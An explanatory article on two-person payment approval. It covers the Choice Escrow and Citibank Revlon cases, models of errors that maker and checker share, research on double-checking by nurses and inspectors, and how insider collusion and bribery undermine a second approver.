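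Wollman thinks dual control makes such a theft much less likely because only one in every few thousand recipients clicks on a malicious link, and two people at the same company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. If each employee had a one in 3,000 chance of clicking, the chance that both would click would be one in nine million, but only if the two risks were independent. They would not be independent if a virus could spread from one office computer to another. Wollman's other reason, which does not depend on this calculation, is that if a thief has only one login, the fraudulent wire waits in a queue, where the other employee may notice a payment that nobody ordered.

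Choice also argued that it was too small for dual control. But the two employees authorised to send wires both worked full time, so one could have entered a wire in the morning and the other could have approved it in the afternoon. The colleague Payne had mentioned was not one of the two. Choice usually knew closing dates in advance, and it could have authorised more people.

The question of good faith bore more directly on what a human reviewer might have noticed. The fraudulent wire carried the note "invoice:equipment", although an escrow company buys little equipment and Choice had included a note on only 13% of its earlier wires. Six bank employees routed Choice's wires to their destinations, but Choice knew that checking for irregularities was not their job. The amount was not unusual enough to raise an alarm either, since Choice had sent a larger wire before. The court treated Payne's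 email about foreign wires as an enquiry, so the bank had not broken a written instruction.

Choice may have lost more than the $440,000, because the appeals court also revived BancorpSouth's claim for its legal fees, which the trial court had dismissed.

Banks do not always win these cases. ECLR's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a legal commentary on the case, contrasts it with *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), in which another federal appeals court found the bank's security procedures commercially unreasonable. The news site Krebs on Security reported in 2012 that a bank had agreed in a settlement to cover a California escrow firm's loss of nearly $400,000 and its legal fees. The settlement sets no precedent, but it suggests that a bank cannot count on passing the loss to its customer.

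### Persuading a customer to accept a control

Article 4A does not command anyone to use dual control. It makes refusal potentially expensive and lets the customer choose. Suppose a theft would cost a company L, its yearly chance of a theft is p₁ with one approver and p₂ with two, and the second approvals cost c a year. If the company bears the loss, dual control pays for itself when

(p₁ − p₂) × L > c.

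In an invented example where the yearly chance of a $440,000 loss is 1% without dual control and 0.1% with it, dual control is worth up to $3,960 a year. If the bank bore the whole loss, the company would save nothing by adopting dual control and would have good reason to avoid the trouble.

This arrangement allows for differences between customers. A company that sends two small wires a year may sensibly refuse dual control, without a regulator having to write an exception. But the company has to estimate the risk well, and Choice's experience suggests that some will not. Choice knew about the scam and refused dual control even though the bank recommended it twice. Kester's reply, as the opinion quotes it, did not answer Payne's question about liability, although the waiver had warned of the risks. One lawsuit cannot show how many other companies adopted dual control for fear of a similar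 loss.

A signed waiver also weakens the bank's incentive to require dual control for wires. BancorpSouth recommended dual control, but it could keep Choice as a customer without it and still pass on the loss from the theft.

Incentives are even weaker when the company deciding whether to use a second approval can pass the harm to others. Choice, an escrow company, held money that belonged to people buying and selling property. If such a company cannot replace stolen money, some of the loss may fall on clients who had no say in its security. Reckless bank loans can similarly hurt depositors, which is one argument for a requirement like BaFin's.

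Requiring dual control would not necessarily have protected Choice either. Payne had already mentioned the easiest way around it, sharing passwords. If one employee had used both logins, a virus on her computer might have captured both passwords.

Article 4A also does not require the bank to check whether the second employee reads what she approves. Under BancorpSouth's dual control, the second employee only had to log in and approve the payment.

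## When a second reviewer catches an error

Even a checker who reads every payment carefully will miss some errors. How well she protects a company against honest mistakes depends on how often she misses them and whether she tends to miss the kinds the maker is prone to make.

### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose the maker gets a share e of payments wrong, and the checker misses a share m of those errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the maker's errors, the share of payments still wrong after approval is e × m.

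Suppose a maker enters 10,000 payments and gets 50 of them wrong, so the error rate e is 0.005. The checker misses one error in five, so the miss rate m is 0.2. She catches 40 errors and lets 10 through. These figures are illustrative, and real rates could be much higher or lower.

Multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure if some errors are shared. A shared error is a mistake that maker and checker both make for the same reason, so the second review cannot catch it. If b is the share of the maker's errors that are of this kind, the share of payments still wrong after approval is

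e × (b + (1 − b) × m).

With b at 0.1, five of the 50 errors are shared and all five get through. The checker also misses 20% of the other 45, which adds nine, so 14 wrong payments go out instead of 10. A third person with the same miss rate would bring the total down to 6.8. If every reviewer misses the same five errors, adding more reviewers can't bring the total below five.

| Who sees the payment | Errors left with no shared errors | Errors left with 10% shared errors |
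|---|---|---|
| Maker only | 50 | 50 |
| Maker and one checker | 10 | 14 |
| Maker and two checkers | 2 | 6.8 |
| Maker and three checkers | 0.4 | 5.4 |

A company can improve on a single checker by adding a second one or by reducing shared errors, for example by giving the existing checker the original invoice instead of the maker's summary. Eliminating shared errors would leave e × m wrong payments, while adding a second checker would leave e × (b + (1 − b) × m²). The two are equal when b = m/(1 + m), about 17% in this example. If 30% of errors were shared, adding a second checker would leave 16.4 wrong payments, while eliminating shared errors would leave 10.

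### Errors that both people make

The simplest reason two people make the same error is that they work from the same source. For example, both punched-card operators might misread a badly written digit. People can also make the same error because they share a mistaken belief. Citibank mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders because the maker and approvers all misunderstood the same software setting.

Two reviewers can also miss the same error even if they share no documents or beliefs. Engineers found a similar problem in safety systems that run two separately written programs, either of which can prevent an accident. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a paper on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) in such systems, summarises Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. When one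 program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Some payments are also harder to check than others. For example, a foreign account number in an unfamiliar format is harder to check than a domestic one. Suppose checkers miss 5% of the errors in one half of the 50 faulty payments and 35% in the other half. The average is still 20%, so one checker lets 10 errors through. Two checkers who never speak to each other would let through 25 × 0.05² + 25 × 0.35², or about 3.1, rather than the 2 we would get by squaring the average miss rate. In general, the chance that both miss an error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of that rate from one error to another.

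Analysts who estimate human error at nuclear plants have a standard method of allowing for such connections, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which dates from the early 1980s. It uses five levels of dependence between one action and the next, from zero to complete. If the second person would fail with probability p at zero dependence, that probability becomes (1 + 19p)/20 at low dependence, (1 + 6p)/7 at moderate dependence and (1 + p)/2 at high dependence.

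These equations have the same form as the formula for shared errors, with b equal to 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. In the payment example, they would leave 12, about 16 and 30 wrong payments. The estimate depends heavily on which level the analyst chooses, and that choice is largely a judgement about how closely the two people's work is connected. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) re-examines the equations.

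### Why a checker misses more

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of breast cancer screening, where only three to five cases in 1,000 involve cancer. The maker in the example above is wrong five times in 1,000, so his checker sees about 200 correct payments for every faulty one.

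A more careful maker can therefore make the checker less effective. If the maker halved his errors to 25 but the checker, who now almost never found anything, began to miss 40% of them, 10 wrong payments would still go out. Airports try to counter this effect by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans, so that screeners find something more often.

Checkers also miss more errors when the queue is long. A checker with 120 payments to approve in an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to read the payee and the amount but probably not to open the invoice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, lists heavy workloads, frequent interruptions and seeing little risk in the particular case among the main reasons why nurses do not follow double-checking rules. People who approve the same supplier's payment every month must often see little risk too.

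*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes similar problems at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks there had become a superficial routine, and staff under time pressure could overlook small differences or skip a check. Some were also reluctant to question a superior's work. A treasury that has a junior employee approve the finance director's entries should expect the same reluctance. Watson and Sides work for a consultancy that advises on such checks, and they give no error rates from the plant, so their account is better evidence that these problems occur than of how much damage they do.

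### Relying on the other reviewer

People often put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Conte and Jacobs (1997) applied the idea to backup checks in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. On this view, a person's effort depends partly on how reliable she thinks the rest of the system is.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested this with 36 participants, nearly all students, who ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Software diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers, and participants could click to check each diagnosis against the raw data. Some were solely responsible for this task. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result counted.

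Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Counting diagnoses that either partner checked, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for pairs. The software made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment could not measure how often people caught errors.

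Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals. A company could copy this by telling each checker which errors she approved, instead of reporting a single error count for the department.

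In those experiments both partners worked at the same time, whereas a checker reviews a payment after the maker has finished. Cymek studied successive reviews in 2024, using simulated mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched the images alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second person searching after the first.

When the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, neither reduced their effort. The pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, she spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspector did, but still found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs again did better than individuals.

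In two earlier experiments on quality control in chemical production, people who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and caught fewer defects than people working alone. Even so, the two partners together caught more defects than one person working alone. The evidence on successive reviews therefore suggests that relying on a colleague reduces the value of a second review but usually does not eliminate it.

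A maker might also become careless because he knows a checker will follow. If m is 0.2, he would have to make more than five times as many errors to leave the company worse off than with no checker. If the checker missed two errors in three, a 50% increase would be enough. In the experiments on successive reviews that Cymek describes, the first person generally did not reduce his effort, so this danger may be smaller than it seems.

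A person can also rely too much on a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked and corrected marks that a robot had apparently already made. The marks were right for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Among the 42 participants included in the analysis, those working alone missed an average of 16% of these five defects (finding 4.2), and those working after the robot missed 34% (finding 3.3).

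Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of each board and took their time. A supervisor who saw only the log of their mouse movements would have thought they were working equally hard. Similarly, a bank's log can show that a checker opened the invoice and kept it on her screen for a minute, but not that she compared the amounts.

The robot experiment has limits, since students who know a researcher is watching may behave better than staff on an ordinary shift. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the research team expects motivation to drop more on long routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek added that researchers need to test this in real workplaces with skilled workers.

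### Retyping instead of reading

The method of checking may matter as much as the checker's effort. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering data. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and then compared the screen with the original by eye, and the third typed it twice so that mismatches would reveal errors. Each student entered 30 sheets containing six types of data.

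Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry, and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Errors gave two-thirds of the students who checked by eye a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a statistic that measures how well the questions in a test agree with one another.

*Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (Hensley, Grob and Barchard, 2011) reports a related experiment comparing three checking techniques. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data as double entry did. Reading the data aloud also worked significantly better than visual checking. Barchard took part in both experiments, so they are not fully independent replications.

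These results favour the payment systems that hide the amount and make the checker enter it herself, and they suggest hiding the account number too. But retyping is much slower than clicking "approve", so a company might reserve it for the fields where a wrong digit would be most costly.

### Double-checks in hospitals

The most extensive research on second checks by working professionals comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the correct drug and dose without hearing what the first nurse expects. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, perhaps by asking, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

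*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that checks by two nurses lead to fewer errors than checks by one. It rated only three of the studies as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant difference in errors, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the procedure.

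The best of the favourable trials in the review covered three hospital wards for elderly patients, where nurses gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. One ward switched from two nurses per dose to one, another switched from one to two, and the third used two throughout as a control. There were 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. In the payment example, a checker who caught 29% of errors would miss about 36 of the 50. But the trial's result is uncertain because the error counts came from patients' charts and incident reports, which leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

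A simulation avoided this problem by planting errors. It randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give either a drug that required a double-check or one that did not. In the double-checking group, 33% noticed a wrong dose and 100% noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the other group. However, the groups gave different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, the one that required a double-check, even without that rule. Detection in the double-checking group still varied widely with the type of error, so a single miss rate for a checker can hide large differences.

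In a larger study, observers in 2016 followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these. The nurses double-checked more than 93% of those doses, which would have looked like high compliance in a report. But only 36 of the checks, about 1% of the number required, were independent, and nearly all the rest were primed.

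The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with the required check and 71 without it. Errors included departures from hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the researchers found no significant effect, but their results were compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. They could not tell whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

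The same nurses sometimes asked for a second check when the rules did not require one. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 among similar doses that only one nurse checked. The second nurse may have been more attentive because a colleague had a particular reason to ask her. The researchers could not control for everything, so nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general.

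Smaller studies describe how individual checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were present when nurses began the double-check and still reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but accepted it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation published in 2025, participants completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items, and only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

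Some evidence supports double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates it with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose, although an observational study like this cannot rule out other explanations. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, also objected to the conclusions of Koyama's review. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are scarce, but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable for a few dangerous drugs, but it is a weaker defence of a rule that covers most doses, because the Sydney nurses almost never carried out the kind of check ISMP recommends.

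### From nurses and students to payment approvers

Payment approval differs from these tasks in ways that could make a checker better or worse at catching errors. She can compare the amount on her screen with an invoice in a few seconds, whereas a nurse may have to calculate a dose from a child's weight at a busy bedside. But wrong payments are probably much rarer than the errors the observers counted in Sydney, so the checker has less reason to expect one. She may do the job for years, while the students in the control room worked for 48 minutes. Experience could make her quicker to notice an odd payment, or make approval a habit.

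The order of work is a closer match, because on an ordinary approval screen the checker sees the maker's payee, account number and amount before forming her own view, as in a primed check or an inspection where the first person's marks are visible. Hiding some fields, giving the checker her own copy of the invoice and telling her which errors she missed would therefore probably help, but 29% and the other hospital figures cannot be assumed to hold for a bank. These experiments also concern honest mistakes. A maker who wants the checker to approve a false payment raises different questions, and researchers have studied some of them in experiments on bribery.

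There appear to be few direct measurements of how often bank checkers catch errors. A bank can count the payments its checkers reject, but not all the errors they miss. If checkers reject 40 wrong payments and the bank later discovers another 10, the apparent catch rate is 80%. The true rate is lower if any errors remain undiscovered. Errors shared by the maker and checker are especially likely to stay hidden, because the company's own records may agree with the wrong payment.

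A bank could get a better estimate by adding faulty test payments to the queue, with a separate block to stop any money from moving. If it planted 100 errors and checkers missed 20, it could be fairly confident that the miss rate for such errors was between about 12% and 28%. The test might also keep the checkers alert, as the fake weapons do at airports. It would be much less useful for estimating b, because the test's designer would struggle to plant a mistake that she and the checkers all believe to be correct.

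## Citibank's mistaken payments and approvers who share a belief

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money. Three people handled the payment in turn, and all three misunderstood the same setting in the payment software.

The public record of this error is unusually detailed because Citibank sued to recover the money and its staff had to give evidence. Judge Jesse Furman held the trial in December 2020. His findings, which Justia reproduces in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, include the emails and when they were sent.

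### A repayment that existed only in the software

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 from a large group of lenders. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020, five of the lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five their interest to date, but it did not have to repay the principal (the money they had lent) in cash.

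Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay five lenders without also paying the others. The easiest way to make the exchange, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay interest to every lender, which Revlon had agreed to, and the staff would redirect the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Someone else would later rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders.

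Nearly all Flexcube payments went to outsiders, so the software sent money out by wire unless the maker overrode that default. To override it for principal, the maker had to enter the wash account in the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields, as Citibank's manual explained. On 11 August, the maker filled in only PRINCIPAL.

The screen made this look sufficient. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it showed the principal going to an internal ledger account, with an instruction to overwrite the default. The firm calls the FRONT and FUND lines "cryptic additions".

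### Maker, checker and approver

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review such a payment. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, worked on Citibank's loans at Wipro, a contractor in India. He entered the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., New York time. He then emailed the checker, Arokia Raj, a Wipro team manager, that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the account from which Citibank paid lenders.

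Raj reviewed the entry and believed the same thing. He emailed Vincent Fratta, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, for final approval, noting that the principal was "set to Wash". Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

Each reviewer learned from an email what he would find, as a nurse does in a primed check, and this may have discouraged a fresh look. But Furman found that all three men thought the PRINCIPAL field was enough, so a reviewer would probably have approved the entry even if he had ignored the emails and studied it himself.

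When Raj released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that "funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether he wanted to continue. Staff called this warning a "stop sign". It did not give an amount or distinguish interest from principal. Raj expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes".

At 6:53 p.m. Ravi sent Raj the supporting documents, as the procedure required. They included screenshots that listed both $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal under the heading "Amount Paid". The screenshots did not make clear to Ravi where the principal had gone, and he saw nothing wrong because he thought the software counted a transfer to the wash account as a payment.

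### The next morning

At about 9 a.m. Raj began a routine reconciliation of the previous day's debits and credits. He quickly found very large discrepancies, realised that the principal had gone to the lenders, and emailed Fratta at 9:37.

Neither man suspected the entry at first. Fratta thought there might be a "tech issue". He sent the support team screenshots to show that the staff had ticked the right boxes, and he warned his colleagues that Flexcube was not working properly. Ravi sent support screenshots too. During the day Fratta learned that the software had worked as designed and that the two missing fields had caused the error. Citibank began asking the lenders for its money at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after Raj's email.

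Raj found the error on Wednesday morning, though he had missed it as the checker the evening before. On Tuesday he had looked at the settings that were supposed to control the money, and on Wednesday he looked at where the money had gone. A third person should normally do the reconciliation, but in this case the new information mattered more than a new person would have.

### Two rulings on the money

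Some lenders returned about $385 million. Ten investment managers, acting for 126 other lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had good reason to want to keep the money, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

Someone who receives money by mistake must normally give it back. New York law makes an exception if the money pays off a genuine debt and the recipient did not cause the mistake by misrepresentation or have notice of it. In February 2021 Furman ruled for the lenders under this exception. The payments matched to the penny what Revlon owed them, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suppose that a bank like Citibank had made such an error.

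The Second Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that judgment in September 2022, in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*. It held that the exception did not protect the lenders, because they had notice of the mistake and because the loan was not due for another three years. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy while the appeal was pending. Raj had discovered the error within a day, but Citibank needed two years of litigation to win its appeal.

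### Eighty-one trillion dollars

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) first reported the error in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, citing an internal account of the event and people familiar with it.

In mid-March, a sanctions filter stopped four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second employee assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the transaction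 at the start of the next business day.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the credit appeared. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* repeats the Financial Times account and adds a statement from the bank. Citigroup confirmed that someone had made an "inputting error" between two of its own ledger accounts, but claimed that a payment of this size could never have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is plausible for $81 trillion, which is far more than any bank has. Entering $280,000 instead of $280 would have been a much less conspicuous mistake and might have passed those other controls.

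Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report that counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. A near miss here means the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Citigroup declined to comment on the figures. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can say how Citigroup compares with the rest of the industry. Several former regulators and bank risk managers thought near misses of this size were unusual, however.

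Citigroup had another near miss in April 2024. The Standard reports that an employee in the wealth-management business pasted an account number into the amount field and almost moved about $6 billion to a customer. The bank noticed on the next business day.

These near misses weaken Furman's inference that the six-eye procedure had generally been successful, which he based on the lack of any earlier error like the Revlon payment. A bank's approvers can miss enormous errors, and the public usually won't hear about them if another control catches them in time. The near-miss counts come from later years, however, and do not show how many of the transactions had a second reviewer, so they cannot establish how often Citibank's approvers failed.

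### Careless reviewers or an uninformative screen

The manual gave the correct instructions, and the Revlon reviewers would have seen that two fields were missing if they had compared it with the entry. Spending five minutes on that comparison would have been reasonable with $894 million at stake.

However, people usually consult a manual when they are unsure, and none of the three men was. Nothing on the screen gave them a reason to doubt the entry either. The best evidence is that even the next morning, when Fratta and Ravi knew the money had left the bank, they went back to the entry, judged it correct and blamed the software. Reading the same screen more carefully the evening before would therefore probably not have helped. This evidence is not conclusive, because people can be slow to find fault with their own work, and someone from another team might have noticed the mistake sooner.

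The stop sign illustrates the problem more exactly. Suppose Raj thought there was one chance in 10,000 that the principal was leaving the bank. By Bayes' rule, a warning should change those odds by the ratio

P(warning | principal leaving) / P(warning | principal staying).

Interest was leaving the bank in either case, so the same warning would presumably have appeared even if Ravi had filled in all three fields. The warning was therefore almost certain to appear whether or not the payment was set up correctly, and even a careful reading gave Raj no reason to change his mind. If the warning had stated the amount, he would have seen either $7.8 million or about $902 million, and the larger figure would have revealed the mistake.

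A fourth approver from the same team would probably have made the same mistake. Someone who had never used Flexcube might have been more useful, because they would have had to look up what the fields meant.

The $81 trillion credit is harder to excuse, because noticing that the amount was not $280 required no knowledge of an obscure setting. If the screen displayed the amount legibly, the second employee simply missed a visible error. But Gandel and Franklin do not describe what the employee saw, and their sources called the back-up system's interface cumbersome. A long row of digits without commas is easy to misread, particularly on a screen that always shows zeros.

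Both errors happened when the normal way of making a payment did not work. In one case, staff recorded the payment as if Revlon were repaying a loan, and in the other they used a screen that hardly anyone knew. Reviewers are least likely to know what a correct entry looks like in such unusual cases, even though a bank might expect them to be most useful there.

### What the approver should have seen

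Ravi, Raj and Fratta were wrong about the fields, but all three knew that the interest should go out and the principal should stay. An approval screen that showed the result of the payment would have let them use that knowledge. The table gives an invented example with the real figures.

| | Expected | If you approve |
|---|---|---|
| Interest leaving the bank | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Principal leaving the bank | $0 | $894 million |
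| Received from Revlon | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Citibank's own money leaving | $0 | $894 million |

The last column should come from the list of wires that the software is about to send. If a programmer instead calculated it from the PRINCIPAL field, assuming that this field alone controlled the principal, the screen would reproduce the reviewers' mistake and make them more confident in it.

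The "expected" column must also have a separate source, or it will just match the maker's entry. Citibank had at least two such sources: a record of the money Revlon had sent for the interest, and its own earlier calculation of the interest due to each lender. Shortly before the wires went out, the team sent the lenders notices of these amounts. One lender's notice listed $29,544.59, but Citibank then sent that lender $3,411,436.99. Software could have compared the two figures before releasing the money.

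Early the next morning, a fund administrator outside Citibank noticed this mismatch and wrote to HPS, one of the investment managers, expressing surprise at a full repayment of principal that the notice had not mentioned. The administrator could see that the payment and the notice disagreed without knowing anything about Flexcube. But HPS did not ask Citibank about it, and noticing a discrepancy is useful only if somebody follows it up.

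Furman suggested that banks could agree to send notices that state the exact payment to expect and explain that any excess is a mistake the recipient may not keep. These notices would make the money easier to recover, while a comparison on the approver's screen might prevent the loss.

An approver can still click past a screen that shows the right figures, as a Citigroup trader in London overrode a warning in 2022 before sending an order that was far too large. One remedy is to hide the amount until the approver types the figure they expect, as some payment systems do. Fratta would presumably have typed $7.8 million, and the software could have stopped the payment. For the Brazilian payments, the second employee could have typed $280 from the original instructions.

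To show approvers the result of a transaction, the bank must build a reliable preview for each kind, including the rare ones where staff improvise. A preview also helps only when the approver knows what the right result is. If Revlon's instructions had led all three men to believe that the company was repaying its loan, they would have expected about $902 million to leave the bank, and a preview showing that amount would have reassured them.

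## Insider fraud and collusion

The three men who approved Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders were all trying to get it right. Companies also rely on checkers to stop employees who are trying to steal. A dishonest maker chooses what to show the checker and can offer her a share of the money.

### The risk of asking for help

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer could send $240,000 to an account he secretly controls. He thinks the company has a 10% chance of tracing the theft to him, and losing his job and going to prison would be as bad for him as losing $500,000. If he can send the payment alone, his expected gain is 0.9 × $240,000 − 0.1 × $500,000, or $166,000.

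Under dual approval he must either deceive the checker or recruit her. If he recruits her and they split the money equally, his expected gain falls to 0.9 × $120,000 − 0.1 × $500,000, or $58,000. But he has to ask her first, and she may report him. If h is the chance that she does, his expected gain is

(1 − h) × $58,000 − h × $500,000.

This is negative once h exceeds about 10%, so he would do better to stay honest even if he thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that she will report him. In this invented example, sharing the money makes the theft less attractive, but the risk of asking her makes it not worth attempting.

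Real thieves probably don't calculate like this, but a risk can deter them even if they misjudge it. Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) ran a bribery experiment in which corrupt pairs faced a small chance of exclusion without pay. The threat significantly reduced bribery, even though participants typically underestimated the chance of discovery.

By the same calculation, dual approval stops deterring theft if the clerk already knows that the checker will agree, because h is then zero and the theft is worth $58,000 to him. Two people who have worked together for years, or who have already covered up a minor breach, may know this about each other. The clerk also runs little risk if the checker approves payments without looking, since he can submit the false payment without asking her to take part.

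### Keeping the checker independent

A second approver deters theft only if she has her own reasons to refuse, so she should not gain from approving a payment or suffer for rejecting it. If the maker writes her annual appraisal, or both earn a bonus on the volume of business they process, she may lose more by refusing than by approving. To prevent this, Germany requires the two departments voting on a loan to answer to different managers.

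The maker and checker also need separate credentials, because a clerk who knows the checker's password can approve his own fraudulent payments without recruiting her or sharing the money. Letting the same two people swap roles is risky too. Suppose Ana and Ben alternate daily between entering and approving payments. If Ana questions one of Ben's payments, he can hold up hers the next day, so each has a reason to be lenient. If the software checks only their current roles, either of them may also be able to approve a payment they entered before the swap.

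Changing who works with whom can make collusion harder. Suppose any one of three checkers can approve a payment, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to cheat. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and a maker who can choose his checker needs only one. If the software picks a checker at random after he submits the payment, the chance that he gets a willing one is 5%.

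None of these precautions helps if the payment never reaches a checker. An insider might split a large payment into several that fall below the approval limit, or use a system that the control does not cover.

### Barings and Punjab National Bank

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because of losses that Nick Leeson had hidden at its Singapore office, where he ran both trading and settlement. Settlement staff confirm trades and arrange the payments for them, so they are normally well placed to notice when a trader gives a false account of his trading.

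If a trader loses £5 million and leaves the loss out of his reports, the exchange will still demand money to cover it. A settlement clerk who receives the demand will find no trade to match it and will ask her manager why. If the trader is also her manager, he can give her any explanation he likes, and head office may never learn that she asked.

Barings is weak evidence of how well a second reviewer resists a determined insider, because nobody independent of Leeson held that role. Adding another clerk to his office would probably not have helped if that clerk also worked for him. But this kind of weakness is fairly easy to find, since a list of who is in charge of each function will show the same name twice.

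Punjab National Bank, an Indian state-owned bank, had a division of duties on paper. In 2018 it disclosed that insiders had helped send fraudulent guarantees over the Swift network without recording them in its core ledger. Such a guarantee is a promise to repay another bank if the customer does not. The other bank can rely on it when lending because an authenticated Swift message gives it good reason to think the promise is genuine.

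An unrecorded guarantee is harder to detect than an unrecorded payment. If an employee wires $240,000 without entering it in the ledger, the bank's account will hold $240,000 less than the ledger shows the next morning. A guarantee takes no money out of the bank until the customer fails to repay, which could be months later. Until then the ledger and the account agree, because neither records the guarantee.

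A list of job titles would not have revealed this problem, and another approver at the same branch might have joined the scheme or trusted the colleagues who ran it. Software that refused to send a guarantee without a matching ledger entry would have been more useful, because the insiders would then have had to record each guarantee where people outside the branch could see it. Head office could have gotten much the same protection by comparing each day's outgoing Swift messages with the ledger.

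### Bribing two officials

Laboratory experiments can show how one more or one fewer approver changes the outcome, which real cases cannot, although the experiments involve small sums and usually students.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) describes a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A player acting as a firm could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the firm a favour. The favour earned the firm 16 units, cost the official 4, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, so a firm could reward a helpful official with more bribes.

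In half the sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Adding a second official made corruption more common. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it.

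This is worse than the theory of shared errors would predict. With honest mistakes, a second reviewer usually does no worse than miss everything the maker missed. If firms had offered the same bribes and the two officials had decided independently, the success rate could not have risen above 25% and might have fallen to about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). If the officials had been exact copies of each other, it would have stayed at 25%. A higher rate means that working with a second official changed how people behaved.

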